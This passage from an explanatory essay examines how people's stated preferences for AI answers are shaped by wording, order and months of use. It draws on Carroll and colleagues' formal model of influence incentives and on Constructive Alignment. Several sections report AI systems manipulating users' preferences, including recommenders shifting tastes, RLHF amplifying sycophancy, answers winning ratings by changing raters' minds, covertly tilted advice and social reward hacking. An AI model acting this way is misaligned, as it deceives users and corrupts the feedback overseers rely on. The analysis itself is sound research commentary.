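The experiment is good evidence that people's explanations are a poor guide to their reasons. The explanations for unnoticed swaps couldn't be told apart from ordinary ones by length or timing, so a company couldn't use these features to filter them out. Wu also cites an older experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and they described differences between the stockings that didn't exist. A comment box beside a thumbs-down button could collect false explanations like these.

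But the experiment doesn't show that the original choices were wrong. Participants saw both answers when they chose, before any swap. They may have chosen for good reasons and then failed to recognise which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked. In ordinary data collection there is no swap, so the recorded label is the one the person chose. To find out whether choices are unstable, researchers have to ask people to choose again, as they did with the ChatGPT users who repeated their comparisons after three days.

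Swaps can also influence later choices. Wu cites experiments in which people later favoured the face they wrongly believed they had chosen. Wu also cites experiments in which secretly reversing people's answers to political questions shifted how they intended to vote. If people partly infer what they like from what they seem to have chosen, then reminding them of a recorded preference could help create it. An assistant that remembers and repeats "you prefer short answers" might have this effect even if the user's original choice was close to a guess.

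### Changing the question to change the answer

The researchers discussed so far were looking for reversals and inconsistencies. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead tried to change people's choices without changing their goals.

Participants watched a vehicle move around a grid. The vehicle lost a point for each move, gained a point for each coin, and gained 50 for reaching the goal. Once participants had learned these rules, they compared pairs of short paths. They could sensibly judge each path by the points collected along it, or by how good the decisions were given what the vehicle could have done. A path that picks up a few coins while heading away from the goal can earn more points than the other path even though its decisions are worse. Training algorithms are designed on the assumption that people use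 one of these standards, and they can learn the wrong preferences if people use a different one.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to push people towards each standard in turn and compared the results with a control group's. In the table, "yes" means a statistically significant shift.

| What the researchers changed | People per group | Shift towards counting points | Shift towards judging decisions |
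|---|---|---|---|
| The interface: each path's score on the chosen standard appeared on screen | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| The training: people learned to apply the standard beforehand | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| The training, followed by choices in a different game | 10 | Yes | No |
| The question: only its wording changed | 9 | Yes, but small | Slight, not significant |

In the last experiment, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The other groups answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In a game with tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, the researchers also tried asking which path people would prefer to start with, hoping they would consider both the points earned and where the vehicle ended up. The new wording didn't clearly have that effect, but it did make people judge more by the quality of the decisions,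 so even researchers who word a question carefully can't always predict what it will make people think about.

The point values stayed the same throughout, so the wording and training changed how people turned those values into choices. This makes the experiments unusually clean evidence of an elicitation effect. They also suggest that the effect can be useful, because in most cases the algorithm learned a better reward function when people's choices moved closer to the standard it assumed. But the researchers could recognise an improvement because they knew the point values, and nobody has such values for comments on a business plan. A company may have good reasons to ask users which answer was "more useful" rather than "more motivating", but its choice of wording partly determines which preferences it finds.

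Raters' beliefs about the system can also affect their choices. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, asked people to choose between faster and more cautious driving by a simulated self-driving car. Some participants had first watched the car drive well, and others had watched it drift across lanes and crash. Those who had seen the crash leaned more towards caution. With 46 people in each group, the difference was small but statistically significant, although neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video. Caution makes sense if the driver is bad, so this difference isn't necessarily a bias. Similarly, a user who has caught an assistant inventing facts might reasonably prefer answers that admit uncertainty. Her choice then reflects her opinion of the assistant as well as her opinion of the answers.

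People can also give different ratings when they know what the ratings are for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who believed their answers would train a system sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it the norms they wanted it to follow. Users might do the same if a note beside a feedback button says that ratings help improve the assistant.

The order of two answers is easier to deal with, because a company can cancel most of its effect by randomising it. Suppose that the user with the business plan has a considered gap of −0.4 and would choose the flattering answer 40% of the time, but that the first position adds 0.5 to an answer's appeal. If the flattering answer always comes first, she chooses it 52% of the time, and if it always comes second, 29%. With a random order she chooses it about 41% of the time, very close to the original 40%. Replacing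 people with AI judges doesn't remove the order effect. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for language models that judge answers, the models saw each pair in both orders. They picked the first answer both times in 15.0% of comparisons, and the second answer both times in 4.2%.

Averaging over the order works because there are only two orders and neither is more correct than the other. There is no comparable way to average over every possible wording, or to decide how much weight to give a thumbs-up relative to a paired choice. A company can randomise between two questions, but the result will still depend on which two it wrote.

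### Paid raters and ordinary users

Most of this evidence comes from people recruited to make judgments, and users of an assistant differ from them in ways that could make elicitation effects weaker or stronger. An annotator has to score whatever appears, even a greeting, while a user can ignore the rating buttons. That option works like an "I don't know" answer and should reduce non-attitudes. A user also knows why she asked the question and may face the consequences of the answer. For example, an engineer who has just run the code has better grounds for judging it than a stranger who has only read it.

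Users, however, have no instructions, so they can interpret "better" however they like, and nobody checks that they are paying attention. A request to choose between two answers can also interrupt their work, and some may click on either one to dismiss it. For these users, the choice is closer to an annotator's forced answer than to a voluntary thumbs-up. In the casino study, people who gamble for pleasure reversed their preferences much as students did, so experience or interest may not solve the problem.

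The repeated comparisons by ChatGPT users are closer to ordinary use because the questions came from the participants' own histories. Participants still changed their choice about a third of the time.

The way a question is asked can explain why the same person answers two forms differently. But if people's answers to the same pairs shifted steadily as they spent more time with an assistant, while the form kept the same wording and a random order, the way of asking couldn't easily explain the shift. The shift would suggest that the considerations people bring to the question have changed.

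## The view that assistants change what their raters want

If months of use can change what people want from an assistant, training on their ratings can reward the assistant for changing what they want. On the third view, even a user who consistently rates flattery highly may enjoy it partly because of the assistant. A company that trains on her ratings then treats the assistant's effect on her as a sign of quality.

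Carroll and colleagues, who criticised the use of a single static reward function, make the formal case for this view. They assume that people's preferences can change and that an AI system can affect how, then work out which behaviour various training objectives would favour. How easily real users' preferences change is a separate, empirical question.

The idea comes from research on recommender systems. A company that scores its recommender on clicks hopes it will find videos people like, but the recommender can also score well by showing videos that make people's clicks more predictable. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) calls such an incentive hidden while the system does not act on it, and warns that a change in the training method can reveal it. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) reports a simulation in which a standard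 learning algorithm learned to shift users' tastes through its recommendations. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) argues that recommenders trained over long periods have a direct incentive to make users' preferences easier to satisfy. The 2024 paper extends the argument to any AI system trained on people's evaluations.

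### A model in which the person can change

Researchers usually describe a learning system's task as a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. At each step, the world is in some state s and the system takes an action a. A transition function gives the probability of each next state s′, and a reward function R(s, a, s′), which stays the same throughout, scores the step. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over a *horizon* of H steps.

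Carroll and colleagues replace this with a *Dynamic Reward MDP*, or DR-MDP, which has five parts:

- **States** (s): the world outside the person, such as the conversation so far.
- **Evaluative states** (θ): anything in the person that affects her judgement, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- **Actions** (a): what the system can do, such as give one answer or another.
- **Transitions**, T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t): the probability of each next state of the world and of the person. Because this depends on a_t, the system's actions can change θ.
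- **Reward functions**, R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}): the score that the person would give a step if she were in state θ.

A person in one evaluative state can score steps that happen while she is in another. On her first day, the user with the business plan can rate flattery she would receive in June, and in June she may rate it differently. A policy therefore has no definite total reward until someone decides which states' scores to add up. A DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best by the scores of every evaluative state the person could reach.

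To define influence, Carroll and colleagues compare a policy with an *inaction policy*, under which the system always does nothing. A policy influences the person if it changes the probabilities of the paths that θ could take:

P(θ_0, …, θ_{H−1} | policy) ≠ P(θ_0, …, θ_{H−1} | inaction).

A training objective has an *influence incentive* if every policy that is best under that objective influences the person. By this definition, a system also influences someone if it keeps her from changing.

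### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he keeps his original outlook or returns to it. His score for each step depends on his outlook:

| Bob's outlook | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
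| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

The best policy under the original Bob's scores is never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he comes to believe them, while the best policy under the converted Bob's scores is always to show them, even if he stops believing them. No policy is best under both sets of scores, so the example is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose that the company adds up the scores Bob gives at the time. The first conspiracy theory costs 100 points, because the original Bob judges it. Each later one earns 100, because the converted Bob does. Over H steps, always showing them earns −100 + 100(H − 1), while doing nothing earns 10H:

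| Horizon | Always do nothing | Always influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Influence is therefore optimal for any horizon above two, although Bob strongly objects at the start.

Carroll and colleagues argue that a higher total score doesn't establish that Bob is better off converted, because adding the scores assumes that he uses the same scale before and after, which is hard to justify. If the converted Bob gave scores of 10 and −10 instead of 100 and −100, always influencing him would earn −100 + 10(H − 1), which is always less than 10H. The original Bob could also exaggerate his objection to protect himself, but the converted Bob could exaggerate in return, and this could go on indefinitely.

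In another of their examples, a person can be in either of two evaluative states. In both, she prefers by 5 points that the system do nothing, but in the second she scores every option 20 points higher. Adding up the scores she gives at the time has the odd result of favouring a move to the second state, even though she opposes it in both.

The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between scores, so the extra 20 points would not change this person's paired choices. Thumbs-up ratings, however, reflect a person's general level of approval. A company that trained an assistant to collect as many thumbs-up as possible over a long period could therefore reward it for making users more generous, whereas training on single paired choices would not.

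The same scores can also describe influence that many people would welcome. Suppose Diana is tired and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes exercise now but will want it once she is energised. If her scores match Bob's exactly, no rule based only on the scores can recommend nudging Diana but leaving Bob alone.

### Ratings at the time, at the start and in retrospect

The best policy depends on which Bob does the scoring. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, five of which mostly try to limit influence or choose a better judge. The other three resemble familiar ways of collecting and using ratings. Each adds up R_θ over the steps, and they differ only in which θ they use. Over three steps, starting with the original Bob, the totals are:

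| Objective | Whose scores count | Always do nothing | Always influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob at each step (θ_t) | 30 | 100 |
| Initial reward | Bob at the start (θ_0) | 30 | −300 |
| Final reward | Bob at the end (θ_H) | 30 | 300 |

A recommender maximises *real-time reward* when its developers train it to collect as many clicks as possible over time. An assistant's developers would do something similar by asking for a thumbs up or down on every reply and training the assistant to maximise the total over a conversation.

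*Final reward* favours influence even over a single step, because the converted Bob gives his own conversion 100 points, while the unconverted Bob gives inaction only 10. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to the standard way of training language models, in which raters judge an answer after reading all of it. An answer can then get a high rating by changing the rater's mind as she reads. For example, a flattering answer may persuade a user that her business plan is excellent before she rates it. An authoritative tone or a convenient omission could have the same effect.

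Under *initial reward*, the system gains nothing by changing Bob's later preferences. This solves the problem if the company measures his preferences before anyone has influenced him. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the company first asks, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. Without them he would return to his original outlook, so the system is preventing a change that would otherwise happen. If he recovered by chance, the best policy would be to convert him again, ignoring his wishes at the time. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*.

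They also describe a more realistic case, in which a company trains a therapy chatbot on the initial preferences of a user called Charlie. He at first endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought, and the chatbot may keep encouraging them when he would otherwise have begun to question them.

Measuring preferences again every few months may not help. The system has kept Bob a conspiracy theorist in the meantime, so he asks for the same thing as before and the new reward model matches the old one. Retraining would break the cycle only if something else had changed Bob before the company measured his preferences again.

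Optimizing for initial reward can even change the preferences it was meant to protect. For example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. The policy that scores best by his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although he would then score every step at −10.

### Why the horizon matters

Under real-time reward, converting Bob becomes worthwhile only from the third step, so a horizon of one or two steps removes the incentive. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result about long horizons. It covers deterministic cases with two evaluative states, where only the system can cause the change from one state to the other and nothing can reverse it. If the system can earn a higher average reward per step after the change than it ever could without it, influence is optimal for every sufficiently long horizon. This is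 because any reward lost in making the change is lost only once, while the gain recurs at every later step.

Suppose candid comments on business plans earn 6 thumbs-up per 100 conversations. Flattering comments put users off and earn only 3 in the first 100 conversations, but users get used to them and then give 8 per 100. After 200 conversations, candour is ahead by 12 to 11. After 300, flattery is ahead by 19 to 18, and its lead keeps growing.

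Short horizons can cause problems too. In another example, a recommender can offer a user either news or clickbait. Clickbait gets more engagement now but less later, because it disillusions her about the quality of the recommendations. A system with a one-step horizon chooses clickbait, since the later drop in engagement doesn't affect its reward. A system can therefore change people even when it optimizes only for the next click. With a longer horizon, the later drop does affect the reward, and news is usually the better choice. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

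A longer horizon allows slower kinds of influence and gives them more time to produce benefits, but it also means that their long-term drawbacks count, so the overall effect depends on the case. A horizon long enough to discourage clickbait might make it worthwhile to get users addicted. In one example that Carroll and colleagues construct, influence is optimal only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps.

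### Influence without intent

None of this requires the system to intend to influence anyone. The definition concerns only which policies score best and what happens to people under them. Carroll and colleagues give the example of an objective that rewards only random behaviour. This objective has nothing to do with people, but it has an influence incentive if random behaviour happens to change their preferences. Meta's chatbot came to say "bye" more often without any plan to end conversations, because responses with that word tended to get hearts. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace growing sycophancy to a similar statistical link between agreeing with the user and earning a high predicted rating.

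Some earlier work used a narrower idea of incentives. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) treats users' preferences as "delicate", meaning hard to score and easy to manipulate. It proposes training agents so that they gain nothing by controlling those preferences. Such an agent doesn't aim to change preferences, but it may still change them by accident. Carroll and colleagues count accidental changes as well, because they doubt that side effects are generally harmless.

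The word "incentive" can mislead, however, because it describes the best possible policy, which real training may never find. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) reports that training can find manipulative policies in at least some simulated settings.

### Whether chat training fits the model

Developers commonly train chat assistants on one answer at a time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that many methods reduce the MDP to a *contextual bandit*, a one-step problem in which each prompt is independent. Training then doesn't reward an answer for making the user easier to please next month. The theorem about long horizons doesn't apply, and the main remaining incentive is to win over the rater within a single answer.

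Whether this training has one step depends on what counts as a step. If a step is a turn in the conversation, the horizon is one. If a step is a *token*, the word or part of a word that a model writes at a time, an answer has hundreds of steps and the rater judges them all at the end, as in final reward. Carroll and colleagues offer both readings and admit that the second stretches the idea of a changing preference. When the raters are paid annotators, the reward also depends on how an answer affects them, not the eventual user.

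To match real training to their objectives, Carroll and colleagues also assume that the state reveals the rater's θ, that people in the same state change in the same way, and that the training covers the states users will be in. A company that pools ratings from millions of people is unlikely to meet these conditions exactly. When these conditions fail, the reward model reflects an arbitrary mixture of people and evaluative states. Carroll and colleagues argue that training on this mixture would probably still reward some undesirable influence, but they can't say which kind.

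One-step training can also optimise over a long horizon. Suppose that a company trains a model to predict whether a user will still subscribe in three months, and the assistant always gives the answer with the highest predicted chance of this. The assistant chooses one answer at a time, but the prediction covers everything that follows, including any change in the user. If the predictions are accurate enough, repeatedly deploying the assistant, collecting new data and retraining the predictor is equivalent to a standard method of long-horizon optimisation. Carroll and colleagues prove this for recommenders, and cite YouTube's use of watch time over a whole session as a real example of the setup. They add that real systems are messier than the proof assumes.

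Researchers are also training assistants directly on longer horizons. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) uses outcomes that arrive later in a conversation, such as a purchase. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) describes a tutor whose reward depends on a whole session with a simulated student, so withholding an answer early can increase the reward. Long horizons are risky because they can reward an assistant for changing its user, but they can be useful for the same reason, since a tutor is supposed to change the student.

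These horizons are still much shorter than six months of use, and the gains so far are uneven. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) found that training on simulated conversations consistently matched or beat single-turn training only with the most human-like simulator. As simulated users become more realistic, companies will probably have more reason to train over longer periods. Even if companies keep using single-turn training, it can change users as a side effect, and those users' later ratings can be used to train the next version.

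### Beliefs and moods

The evaluative state θ includes much more than preferences. Someone who has just eaten breakfast no longer wants an assistant to order it. A user who discovers that an assistant invented a source will rate its answer lower. In both cases the learned reward function changes, although few people would say that the person's values have. Carroll and colleagues agree that such changes generally shouldn't count as changes in the reward function. But they define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning method would infer from her at the time, and current methods can't cleanly separate preferences from beliefs and moods. What they call an influence incentive may therefore be only an incentive to inform people.

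The definition also makes it harder to distinguish elicitation effects from exposure effects. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues changed people's choices by changing only the display. A reward function learned from those choices would have changed too, even though the participants' goals had not.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a finer division. They separate a person's beliefs, b, from her preferences, θ. They also separate the AI's action, a, from the way designers present information and ask for input, m. With x as the state of the world, the model becomes

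(x_{t+1}, θ_{t+1}, b_{t+1}) ~ P(· | x_t, θ_t, b_t, a_t, m_t).

In principle, this lets us ask whether a shift came from the assistant's answers or from the feedback form, and whether it changed what the user wants or only what she believes. But nobody observes b or θ directly, so a company would have to infer both from the same behaviour. If the user starts to prefer flattering comments, she may have come to value encouragement more, or to believe that her plan deserves the praise.

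### What counts as doing nothing

In the example, the system can leave Bob alone. An assistant cannot do the same, because even a refusal or an empty reply affects the user. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) points out that inaction is not always safe either. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the inaction policy is hard to define in practice. In the clickbait example, they treat showing news as inaction, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary. Studies of social media have compared a platform's algorithm with a chronological feed, random recommendations, a different algorithm or no platform at all.

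The timing of the comparison matters too. *Low impact agency* (2023) distinguishes three baselines, which give different answers for someone who has used an assistant for six months:

- **The initial state:** what she wanted on her first day.
- **Inaction from the start:** what she would want now if the assistant had never acted.
- **Inaction from now on:** what she would come to want if it stopped today.

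Carroll and colleagues use the second. The first would count ordinary learning as influence, such as when a novice programmer outgrows long explanations. The third leaves out any influence the assistant has already had on the user.

The second baseline still requires guessing what she would have done instead. In the earlier example, months with a flattering assistant added 0.8 to the appeal of flattering answers. If she would otherwise have used a rival that added 0.5, this assistant's influence is only 0.3. If she would have shown her plans to a friend who flattered her just as much, the assistant's influence is zero.

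The choice of baseline affects what counts as influence more than what training favours. None of the three objectives refers to the inaction policy, so under real-time reward, showing Bob conspiracy theories for three steps earns 100 points against 30 whatever the baseline. But if a rival system would have converted him anyway, the same policy no longer counts as influence. Kanwal and Tran regard influence on preferences as unavoidable and not bad in itself. If the rival, the friend and working alone would each have shaped the user's taste differently, no available baseline leaves that taste unshaped.

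## The view that every preference is formed in interaction

On the fourth view, teachers, colleagues and earlier software all helped shape what the user with the business plan wants from comments, and the assistant is only the latest influence. She never had a preference free of such influences that a better feedback form could uncover. A company that accepts this view would ask which effects on her it should allow, instead of trying to subtract the assistant's effect from her ratings.

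### Where economists think preferences come from

Economists long took preferences as given. In *Endogenous Preferences*, Bowles (1998) illustrates this assumption with Thomas Hobbes's image of men springing out of the earth like mushrooms, fully grown and with no ties to each other. Bowles argues that markets, firms and other institutions shape people's tastes and values as well as serving them. These institutions frame choices, reward some motives over others, influence which social norms survive, set people's daily tasks and affect how people learn from one another.

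Tasks alone may have a broad effect. Bowles cites a 1965 experiment in which Paul Breer and Edwin Locke had people work on different sets of tasks for less than four hours. The tasks changed people's views about how to organise a work group, and even their abstract values about the individual and society.

Bowles distinguishes a change in preference from a change in behaviour. If a user accepts flattery because her assistant offers nothing else, only her behaviour has changed. But if she then wants flattery from her colleagues too, the preference has become a general reason for what she does. This matters for policy because a new institution may change the preferences that people use to judge it. A company that uses today's ratings to predict how users will react to a new assistant could therefore be wrong.

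The evidence for this view is uneven. Bowles admits that few of the effects he describes have enough support to convince a confirmed sceptic. Bowles and Polanía Reyes (2009), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, later drew on 51 experimental studies and found that incentives often weaken altruism and other social motives, but sometimes strengthen them. Kranton (2017), in *The Devil is in the Details*, judged that economics had "(almost) caught up" with Bowles. But Arlen and Kornhauser, in *Does the Law Change Preferences?*, examined claims that criminal and civil law change what people want and concluded that none of them showed such a change.

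Even strong evidence of this kind would show only that institutions shape many preferences. Bowles himself quotes psychologists who think that people are born liking sweetness and disliking pain. The word "every" is therefore too strong, although preferences about how blunt a chatbot should be are not innate.

### Why no arrangement is neutral

Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, ask how the director of a cafeteria should arrange the food if customers tend to take whatever comes first. She could put first what she thinks is best for them, choose an order at random, try to make them fat, or give them what they would choose on their own. The last option, though it sounds the most respectful, isn't available if the order largely determines what customers take, because they then have no prior choice for her to follow. She still has to put something first.

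An assistant's answers can't be neutral, even if a feedback form shows them in random order, because every comment on a business plan has some tone and draws attention to some points before others. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) reports that language models also covertly tilt advice towards their own opinions. Changing the models' internal activations along a direction linked to agreement with the request could reverse their replies, and a change half as large had an intermediate effect. When openly asked to argue for one side, the models did so faithfully, so the tilt depends on how the user frames the request.

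Sunstein and Thaler's claim is narrower than the fourth view, because they say that people lack settled preferences only in certain domains and within a certain range. Customers' dislike of terrible food is settled, for example, so a cafeteria that serves it will lose them regardless of where it places the salad.

### Whether governing preferences is paternalism

If a company deliberately influences what its users come to want, it seems to be deciding what is good for them. Sunstein and Thaler accept the label "paternalism" and argue that some form of it is unavoidable. As a safeguard, they require that people can opt out. For example, an employer may enrol workers in a pension plan automatically as long as the workers can easily leave.

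That influence is unavoidable does not by itself show that planners should aim it at people's welfare. A company could accept that every tone has some effect on what users want and still refuse to choose a tone for that effect. The ability to opt out also protects people less when the influence changes the preference itself. An assistant might have a setting for blunt comments, but a user who has come to enjoy praise has little reason to turn it on.

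Sunstein (2017) offers a further defence in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, which judges a nudge by whether the people nudged consider themselves better off. A nudge is a change in choice architecture that leaves people free to choose. A GPS device passes this test because it picks the route and leaves the destination to the driver. Many people also want help with their own impulses. In Sunstein's informal survey of about 200 people, 70% said they had some problem with self-control.

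The test works less well if the nudge also changes what the person wants. Sunstein imagines Mary, whose employer enrols her in a cheap health plan with limited cover. She likes it and doesn't want to switch. If her employer had instead enrolled her in an expensive plan with fuller cover, she would have liked that one just as much. Sunstein concedes that Mary's approval can't settle which plan the employer should choose, and that someone has to judge which is better for her. The test still rules out plans that she would dislike afterwards.

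Sugden (2017), in *'Better off, as judged by themselves'*, replies that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two readings of their test, and that their case would have been less persuasive if they had kept to one. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, objects to using a person's "purified" preferences, cleaned of errors, as the standard for correcting her choices. Behavioural economists find that people don't have a stable ranking to purify. This objection is a particular problem for the fourth view, which starts from the same finding. A company that adopts the view has to defend a judgement about which wants are worth encouraging, because it can't say that it is merely helping users get what they already wanted.

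### What Constructive Alignment proposes

Kanwal and Tran try to state such judgements openly, in a proposal that they call *Constructive Alignment*. It rests on three claims about preferences:

- **They are layered.** People have short-term wants, practical goals, longer commitments tied to their identity, and abstract values. The user may want praise tonight, funding by spring, and to be someone who can take criticism.
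- **They are dynamic.** They change with age, mood, circumstances and the passage of time.
- **They are constructed.** People form them through experience, tools, other people and even the questions that researchers ask.

An assistant should still try to improve a person's well-being, which it can only estimate, but it may do so only in ways that meet five conditions. Kanwal and Tran call these *meta-preferences*:

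- **Inner coherence:** the assistant shouldn't create much lasting conflict between the layers, as it would by satisfying a wish for praise at the cost of the funding.
- **Reflective endorsement:** the person should still support the course of events when she looks back on it.
- **Bounded influence:** the assistant shouldn't move her preferences too far from where they would have gone under some alternative.
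- **Epistemic integrity:** her factual errors on matters that affect her preferences shouldn't be expected to grow. Flattery that makes her overestimate the plan's chances would break this condition.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** when it is unclear what she wants, the assistant should keep her options open.

The conditions must be met together. An assistant could achieve perfect coherence by talking the user out of seeking funding, since her wish for praise would then conflict with nothing. Kanwal and Tran give formulas for the first four conditions but only describe the fifth. They report no experiment, and Constructive Alignment is a proposal that has not yet been tested empirically.

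### Bounded influence with two answers

Bounded influence is the condition that bears most directly on ratings. Let π be the assistant's policy and π₀ a *reference policy*, which supplies the alternative for comparison. If θ_t is a person's preference state at time t, the gap between the two policies is

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t]),

where E is the average and d is a measure of distance. A policy is acceptable only if

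Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every step.

B is a budget for the total influence over the whole period, and δ_max is a cap on the gap at any one time.

Suppose that the only options are the flattering answer A and the candid answer B, and that θ_t is the user's probability of choosing each. The distance can then be the difference in A's share. She starts at 40%, and four months with the assistant bring her to 60%. The company sets the cap at 15 percentage points and the budget at 40. The made-up figures below compare the assistant with three possible references:

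| | Assistant | Working alone | Rival assistant | Candid mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 45% | 40% | 43% | 38% |
| Month 2 | 50% | 40% | 46% | 36% |
| Month 3 | 55% | 40% | 49% | 34% |
| Month 4 | 60% | 40% | 52% | 32% |
| Largest gap from the assistant | | 20 | 8 | 28 |
| Sum of the gaps | | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Does the assistant pass? | | No | Yes | No |

The formula doesn't account for the direction of a change. An assistant that taught the user to value criticism, and so moved her from 40% to 20% at the same pace, would also fail when compared with the user working alone.

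Other problems come from the way the limits work. Kanwal and Tran intend δ_max to limit the *speed* of change, but it limits the size of the gap. A jump of 14 points in one month would pass, while a drift of 4 points a month would fail in the fourth month, at 16. Capping the monthly change in the gap would fit their purpose better. The budget also counts a permanent shift again every month, and a shift of only 5 points would exceed the budget of 40 in the ninth month, so a company would have to set the budget for a fixed period.

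Averages can also hide influence. If half of all users moved from 40% to 70% and the other half from 40% to 10%, the average would stay at 40% and the measured gap would be zero. Comparing the full distributions would show that everyone had moved by 30 points. The cap should probably apply to the distance between distributions, at least when an assistant may be dividing its users.

### Who chooses the reference policy

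A company that can choose its own reference has an obvious reason to pick the rival assistant. Kanwal and Tran leave the choice open. They suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education, and say that culture and stage of life also matter. They concede that no intervention is an unsuitable reference where people's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination, because staying close to it would preserve the harm.

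Expertise alone doesn't settle who should decide. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) separates performing well from having the authority to act, and defines legitimacy as a widespread belief, among those subject to a power, that its use is rightful. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) adds that even a correct decision lacks legitimacy if people can't challenge it through a recognised procedure. Requiring such a procedure seems safer here than relying on belief, because an assistant that shapes preferences could also shape its users' belief that its influence is rightful. A company could at least publish its reference and limits before measuring anything, and let outsiders contest them.

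### Whether preferences are the right target at all

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are the wrong target for alignment because people construct them from reasons and values. In their model, a person evaluates the options by separate standards, such as honesty and kindness, weighs these against each other where she can, and then chooses. A user's vote for a flattering answer records only the choice.

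Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align an assistant with standards for its role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in it. They suggest that a good assistant admits uncertainty about what a person wants, helps her make hard choices without pretending to know the best option, and lets her values grow without manipulating them. It also respects other people. They point out that much training already works somewhat like this, since annotators usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, which may differ from what the annotators would want as users.

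This narrows the role of user feedback. Ratings could help an assistant learn how one person likes to receive comments, while the agreed standards would determine whether it may flatter her. Relying on agreed standards also offers an answer to the question of who should choose the reference policy. But people's idea of a helpful assistant may depend on the assistants they have used, so assistants could still influence the target even if it were set by standards rather than preferences.

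*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) explains why assistants' influence on preferences may grow. As assistants remember more and do more for their users, people may experience them as companions, and people take advice more readily from those they feel close to. The relationship then affects both what a person wants and how she judges the assistant, which makes alignment a "non-stationary target". Kirk and colleagues call it *social reward hacking* when an AI uses social cues to shape preferences in ways that earn short-term rewards, such as high ratings, at the expense of long-term well-being. They acknowledge that much of the research on how people respond to computers comes from single sessions, which can't establish how a long relationship changes someone.

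Their examples also make it harder to assume that a reference policy is harmless. Users of AI companions have reported heartbreak after a change in content rules and distress during routine maintenance. Switching off an assistant is a substantial intervention for someone already attached to it.

### Whether the view can call any change bad

Someone who holds the fourth view, that interaction forms every preference, can still judge a preference by how it formed, even though they can't appeal to an original preference underneath. All beliefs have causes too, yet a belief that comes from checking the evidence is better founded than one that comes from a forged document. So it doesn't follow from the fourth view that a taste for flattery is as good as any other preference.

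Votes alone don't contain the information needed for such a judgement. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who puts career before relationships. The ranking is the same whether it comes from ambition or from social pressure. The paper proposes *thick models of value*, which record what a person cares about and why, to help distinguish a change of mind the person would endorse from drift or manipulation. It acknowledges that this work is still mostly theoretical. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) likewise concludes that developers need to understand what caused a change in preferences before deciding whether training should follow it.

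Some cases are then fairly easy to judge. If the user came to prefer flattering comments because the assistant invented praise from investors, the change fails the condition on factual errors, however happy she is with it. The case is harder if nobody deceived her and she has grown so used to warmth that she now finds candid comments cold. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that it isn't obvious how to separate legitimate from illegitimate changes in values. Here the company would have to decide whether warmer comments are good for her, the kind of judgement Sunstein could not avoid making for Mary.

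## Does using an assistant change what people want from it?

Before a company can judge whether warmer comments are good for its users, it has to know whether the assistant changed their taste for warmth. Comparing an assistant's regular users with other people can't establish this, because those who already like warmth may be the ones who stay. If researchers instead assign people to assistants at random, the groups should start out alike, and a later difference between them probably comes from the assistant. Several teams have run such experiments, but nearly all concern emotional support and personal advice, so the results may not apply to an engineer who asks for code.

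### A month with a warm or a cold assistant

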